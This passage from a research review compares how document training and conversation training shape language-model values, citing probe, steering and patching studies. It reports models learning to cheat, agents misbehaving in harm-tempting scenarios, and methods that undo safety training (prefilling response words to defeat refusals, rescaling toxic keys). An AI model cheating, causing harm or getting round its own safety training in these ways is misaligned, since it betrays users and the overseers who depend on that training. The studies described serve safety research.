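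The experiments differ in other ways too, as Jose and Stastny partly acknowledge. The documents that excused cheating also taught the model a new association between cheating and helpfulness. They had to prevent a change in the model, while the consequentialism documents had to cause one. A model can also show consequentialism by choosing different arguments on a questionnaire, and those choices may be easier to shift than its conduct as an agent.

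The dispatch results offer limited support for the distinction. The controls leaned towards profit after ambiguous examples, so charter documents had to work against an existing tendency that helped the profit documents. In GLM-4.5-Air, the profit motive also survived conflicting examples better than the charter motive did. Gemma 3 27B did not show this pattern. With 2% charter examples, its profit model chose the cheapest crew only 17% of the time.

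Novelty doesn't guarantee success either. The quarantine token studied by O'Brien and colleagues was new to the model but worked reliably at only one model size. The documents' content also mattered. In reinforcement learning, documents that tied the token to baking or the Golden Gate Bridge often failed to stop misalignment from spreading.

A cleaner test would use the same invented association for both tasks. Researchers could first train a model on documents saying that charter-following dispatchers distrust written contracts, then on a second set saying that these dispatchers trust them. By varying the size of the first set, they could measure how much text it takes to override an association of known strength. The comparison would then not depend on what pretraining had taught the model about cheating.

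### Evidence from other settings

Documents can change behaviour without affecting what a model learns later, so a high score after both stages doesn't prove steering. Baines and colleagues separate the two effects with an interaction term:

$$I = T(D,E) - T(0,E) - T(D,0) + T(0,0)$$

Here $T$ is the strength of a trait, $D$ means the model trained on the documents, $E$ means it trained on the later examples, and 0 means it skipped that stage. If documents alone raise a trait by 10 points and examples alone raise it by 20, the two together should raise it by 30 without steering. If they raise it by 45 instead, $I = 15$, which is the part due to steering.

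They applied this to an experiment by Li and colleagues (2026), in which documents connected a liking for cream cheese with either affordability or American values. Later examples taught only the liking for cream cheese. Across six models and both values, $I$ was clearly positive in six of twelve cases, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in the other five. Steering therefore occurs but is hard to predict, since a model with a strong effect for one value often had none for the other.

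Baines and colleagues also repeated a more serious experiment by Li and colleagues, and this time the documents offered some protection. They trained Qwen2.5 32B on documents explaining a set of values, then on conversations that applied those values, and tested it in scenarios that tempt an agent to cause harm. The table shows how often the model misbehaved as they replaced some of the conversations with ones that violated the values.

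| Conversations that violate the values | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

When 20% of the conversations violated the values, misbehaviour reached 67% even with the documents, about the same as in the original model. In Qwen3 32B, misbehaviour returned to its original level only when 80% of the conversations did. The documents' effect may have lasted better than in the dispatch test because the other conversations supported the values, whereas most of the dispatch examples were neutral.

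Both groups did few independent runs. Baines and colleagues trained most versions once, so a gap of a few points between two models may be chance, although a fall from 90% to 13% surely isn't. Jose and Stastny repeated the reinforcement learning but tested only one main model in one environment. They also started with a finished assistant and updated it through an adapter, while Baines and colleagues started with base models and trained all the weights. This difference may partly explain Jose and Stastny's failure.

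Document training can also damage a model's preferences in general. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists this as a known problem with the method, and Baines and colleagues found that GLM-4.5-Air's preferences became less coherent after midtraining. A model with less settled preferences might be easier to sway with 164 examples, whatever the documents taught it.

Dispatch is also a simple task in which the model picks one name from a short list, and its charter has no moral weight outside the invented world. A real constitution can draw on ideas about honesty and harm that the model already learned in pretraining. Both groups relied on published methods, and Baines and colleagues expect leading developers to have better ones. Anthropic's documents kept their benefit through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, but no outside group has been able to test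 whether the benefit would survive a small share of conflicting examples.

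## What probes find inside the model

After training on a few examples that favoured profit, Baines and colleagues' charter model could still recite the charter but usually chose the cheapest crew. It may still have worked out which crew the charter favoured and then ignored the result, or it may have stopped working this out. Either would explain its answers, but examining its activations might show which happened.

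### Training and testing a probe

To find out, researchers could run the model on several hundred lists of crews and save its activation at one layer and one position, such as the last token of the prompt. Each activation is a vector $h$ of a few thousand numbers. The researchers would label it 1 if the charter favours the first crew on the list and 0 if it favours another. A linear probe then estimates the probability of a 1:

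$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Training the probe adjusts only $w$ and $b$, so the language model does not change. The probe's accuracy on new lists measures how easily a simple classifier can read the charter's choice from the activations. The new lists should use new crew names, or the probe might succeed by memorising names.

A probe can also score well by learning to compute something that the model doesn't compute. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes checking for this with a control task, in which the same kind of probe has to learn random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 94% on the real labels and 60% on the random ones has a selectivity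 of 34 points. If it scored 90% on the random labels, its 94% on the real ones would be weak evidence about the model.

A probe can succeed because the information is already plain in the input. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes to tell AI-written texts from human ones. The probes did well, but classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well. The probes therefore showed that the information was available to the model, but not that the model had worked anything out.

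### Changing the activations

A model may compute information that has no effect on its answer. For example, an activation might contain two numbers. The first, $h_1$, is 1 if the model lacks the fact a user wants and −1 if it has it. The second, $h_2$, is 1 if the user sounds doubtful and −1 if not. If later layers compute the score for "I don't know" as $0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2$, a probe can read perfectly from $h_1$ whether the model has the fact, yet the model answers "I don't know" only to doubtful users. Changing $h_1$ from −1 to 1 has no effect on the score, while the same change to $h_2$ raises it by 4.

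Researchers can run this kind of test on real models by changing the activations and watching the behaviour. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction $v$ to the activation $h$, which becomes $h + \alpha v$. Ablation removes the part of $h$ that lies along $v$. Activation patching replaces $h$ with the activation from another prompt or another model.

These tests need controls too, because strong enough steering disrupts any model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, steered a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. As they increased the steering strength $\alpha$ from 0 to 10, the model's accuracy on knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to zero. A change in its refusals at that strength would reveal little about how it normally refuses.

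### Wrappers and bypasses

Early studies of this kind suggested that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's abilities in place. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small networks to count how often a letter such as *a* appeared in a string, then fine-tuned them to count *b* instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* appeared one more time than *a*, so a network could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

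Networks with little earlier practice at counting *b* learned this shortcut. Afterwards they seemed unable to count *a*, but probes could usually still read the number of *a*'s from their activations. When Jain and colleagues deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the networks counted *a* well again and got worse at the new task. The researchers call such a small addition a "wrapper" around the original ability.

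Further training also reversed the change. These networks relearned to count *a* in about 3,000 steps, while control networks that had started out counting *b* needed about 4,500. Networks with more early training in counting *b* recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps.

A test on models that write short children's stories gives clearer evidence that an ability survived fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. Before the retraining, one of the fine-tuned models wrote twists at the same rate as the control, which makes the two easy to compare.

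| Training steps | Stories with a twist, fine-tuned model | Stories with a twist, control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The fine-tuned model's head start suggests it had kept some of the ability. But nearly all the percentages Jain and colleagues report for this test are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may be based on only a few stories.

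Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how direct preference optimisation makes GPT-2 medium less toxic. Part of each layer in this model computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation entering that part of the layer. Each key $k_i$ detects a pattern in $x$, and the function $f$ is close to zero if the pattern is absent. If the pattern is present, the layer adds the value $v_i$ to the activation, which makes certain words more likely.

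Lee and colleagues trained a probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then looked for value vectors in the model that pointed in the same direction. Many of these promoted insults and swear words. Subtracting the probe's direction from the model's activations lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, so the direction affected what the model wrote.

Preference training lowered the score to 0.208 but barely altered the toxic keys and values. Instead, tiny changes throughout the earlier layers shifted $x$ away from the toxic keys, so the model used the toxic values less. To reverse the effect, Lee and colleagues multiplied just seven toxic keys by ten. The score rose to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

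However, making the keys more sensitive is different from undoing what the training did. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested the explanation more directly by taking several models before preference training and giving their toxic neurons the activations they had after it. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of the full drop in toxicity. The toxic components survive training, but bypassing them explains only a small part of the improvement.

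Both of the original experiments used plain text rather than user and assistant turns. Jain and colleagues trained networks on strings and simple stories, and Lee and colleagues had a model continue sentences from Wikipedia. Training on plain text can therefore also produce a shallow, reversible change.

### Truth and refusal before and after chat training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with the assistants trained from them. To find a model's "truthfulness direction", they averaged its activations on true statements and subtracted the average on false ones. The direction was very similar before and after post-training. On statements about cities, a probe built from the Llama 3.1 8B base model classified the assistant's activations with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for a probe built from the assistant itself. Steering with the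 base model's direction also changed the assistant's true-or-false answers as effectively as steering with the assistant's own direction.

They used the same method to find a "refusal direction" from harmful and harmless requests, and this one did change. The table shows the effects of adding different versions of it to the assistant or removing them.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
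|---|---|---|
| No change to the assistant | 98% | 0% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |
| Model after supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
| Finished assistant | 1% | 100% |

Training had evidently changed how the assistant refuses, so that the base model's direction barely affected its refusals. The change was less complete after supervised fine-tuning alone, when adding the base model's direction still made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests.

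A new internal direction does not make a behaviour robust, though. Qi and colleagues showed that forcing the first few words of a response can defeat refusals in models of this kind. A model also doesn't need a new direction to refuse ordinary harmful requests, since Chen and colleagues reproduced those refusals by training only a base model's output layer.

### The same text, read differently

Laubrock asked whether post-training changes the information a model represents or how the model uses it to answer a question. The study covers six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. Each model read German texts and judged whether a human or an AI had written them. Laubrock gave both versions of each model the same plain prompt, without a chat template.

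The measure is sensitivity, $d' = \sqrt{2}\, z(\mathrm{AUC})$. The AUC is the probability that a random AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a random human one, and $z$ converts it to a scale on which 0 is chance. A $d'$ of 1 means an AUC of about 76%, and a negative $d'$ means the model tends to give human texts higher "AI" scores than AI texts.

Probes separated the texts well, with a median $d'$ between 1.35 and 3.70 depending on the kind of text. The models' own answers were often near chance or below it, and post-training lowered the answers' $d'$ by an average of 0.34.

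Laubrock used model stitching to locate the change, building hybrids from the lower layers of one version and the upper layers of another. Laubrock then used activation patching to identify which parts of the prompt accounted for the difference. The table gives results for Apertus 1.5 8B, which has 32 layers, on summaries of textbook chapters.

| Model | $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −0.04 |
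| First 8 layers from the base model, the rest fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| First 8 layers fine-tuned, the rest from the base model | −0.50 |
| Fine-tuned, with the base model's activations for the text at layer 16 | −0.11 |
| Fine-tuned, with the base model's activations for the question after the text at layer 16 | 0.41 |

These results suggest that post-training changes more than style but doesn't rewrite the whole model. The first eight layers were enough to remove the base model's ability to make the judgement, whereas a change only in style should have depended on the upper layers and left the quality of the judgement the same. By the middle of the network, swapping the activations at the question restored the lost ability, while swapping those at the text made little difference. Fine-tuning had mainly changed how the model used the text when processing the question.

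Post-training sometimes changed the text's representation too. In Apertus, the change in the lower layers accounted for part of the difference. The text's representation mattered more in a second task, where models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could read the truth almost perfectly from every model, but some base models answered badly until post-training improved them. In OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning raised $d'$ from 0.80 to 3.36. Giving the base model the fine-tuned model's layer-12 activations for the statement produced 82% of that improvement.

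Laubrock also showed that a little training can redirect how a model uses what it represents. Laubrock trained copies of OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 judgements about who wrote a news text. With correct labels, $d'$ on a separate set of newspaper articles was 2.18, compared with −0.06 with random labels. But it fell to −0.58 on short chat messages, because the features that indicate AI authorship in news indicate human authorship in chats. Probe results on the texts themselves hardly changed, so the model had learned to use information it already had.

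Candour could work the same way. Both before and after training, a model might represent that it doesn't know a footbridge's age, and training might change only whether the model uses that representation when it answers a question about the age.

The evidence about where the difference lies in the model is less certain than the evidence about behaviour. Only two models had suitable intermediate versions for the authorship test, and some hybrids did better or worse than both models they came from. Stitching can therefore show which weights are responsible for the difference, but not how they produce it.

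### Three ways to teach refusal

Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of teaching three base models to refuse harmful requests: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on answers that first reason about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, attacks from one standard test succeeded 34.3% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 6.7% after fine-tuning on the reasoning answers, and 1.2% after ORPO.

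The methods also produced different refusal directions. In all three models, the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the fine-tuning and ORPO directions were strongest in the middle layers, while the reasoning direction grew gradually through the network. Patching individual parts of Llama showed that one attention head worked against refusal after ordinary fine-tuning, and less so after the other two methods.

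Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method affects how a model computes refusal, beyond the effect of the data. But the data were only partly matched. The two kinds of fine-tuning used 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety-related prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset. Adding reasoning also adds content, so comparing training with and without reasoning is similar to comparing explaining a behaviour with only demonstrating it, which made a large difference in Kutasov and colleagues' conversations. All three methods trained on prompts and answers, so the study doesn't test the effect of training on documents.

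### Traces of narrow training

Training a model on documents can leave traces in its activations even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts through SDF. They ran each model and the version from before fine-tuning on random web text, and averaged the difference between their activations over the first few tokens. They translated this difference into words, and also used the difference itself to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model taught false facts about baking, the top words included "Culinary", and when they steered the model as it wrote a joke about a barista, it produced text about baking cakes.

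An AI agent with these results identified the general subject of training for 91% of the models. An agent without them identified it for only 39%, even though it could question each model 50 times.

The traces appeared in plain web text even when the training data had been conversations, such as ones giving bad medical advice, so chat markers did not confine this part of the change to chats. Broad chat training left little or no trace, so how narrow the content is seems to matter more than its format.

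Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. In three small models, they replaced the activations along the trace with the original model's. The models then predicted their training documents less well, but two of them predicted ordinary web text better. Mixing web text into the training data removed most of the trace. This weakened belief in the false facts only slightly in two of the models, but considerably in Llama 3.2 1B. An obvious trace is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the false facts deeply.

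### The missing comparison of formats

None of these internal studies varies the format while holding the content fixed. Du et al. compare models before and after their developers' full post-training, and Minder et al. study models whose training data differs in both subject and format. The closest comparisons of format, by Kutasov et al. and Slocum et al., measured behaviour. Slocum et al. also used truth probes to compare prompts with documents, but not documents with conversations.

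A suitable experiment would compare four ways of teaching candour: a system prompt, tagged text, documents and conversations. The three trained versions would start from the same base model and use the same update method, cases and number of tokens that carry loss. Each document would quote the AI's answer in full, so that it demonstrated candour as the conversations did. A further version would put the documents inside a chat template, with the loss on the same tokens, to separate the effect of the chat markers from that of the prose. All the trained versions would then learn to converse from the same ordinary data.

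A system prompt has no tokens that carry loss, so the researchers would have to match it by behaviour instead. They could save several checkpoints of each trained model and choose the one that admits ignorance on ordinary questions as often as the prompted model does.

Researchers would then train one probe on the starting model to detect questions it can't answer, using chats and plain text, and apply it to every version. If the probe failed on one version, a new probe trained on that version could show whether the information had disappeared or was only represented along a different direction. They would also steer each model towards "unknown" on questions it can answer, and compare the effect with steering in random directions and with the starting model's response.

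| Effect of steering towards "unknown" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model admits ignorance more often in chats and in plain text | The lesson connects candour to what the model knows, in any format |
| It does so only in chats | The chat markers confine the lesson |
| It does so in neither, but often writes "I may be wrong" anyway | The model learned a phrase that doesn't depend on what it knows |

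The researchers could also use patching, swapping activations between each trained model and the starting model, first for the words that name the subject of a question and then for the words that follow. If training on documents changed how the model represents the subject, and training on conversations changed only how it uses that representation, this would be direct evidence that the format affects which part of the model's processing the training changes. They would still have to repeat the tests with a user who insists on an answer, and again after unrelated fine-tuning, because a change can reach the early layers and still be easy to reverse.
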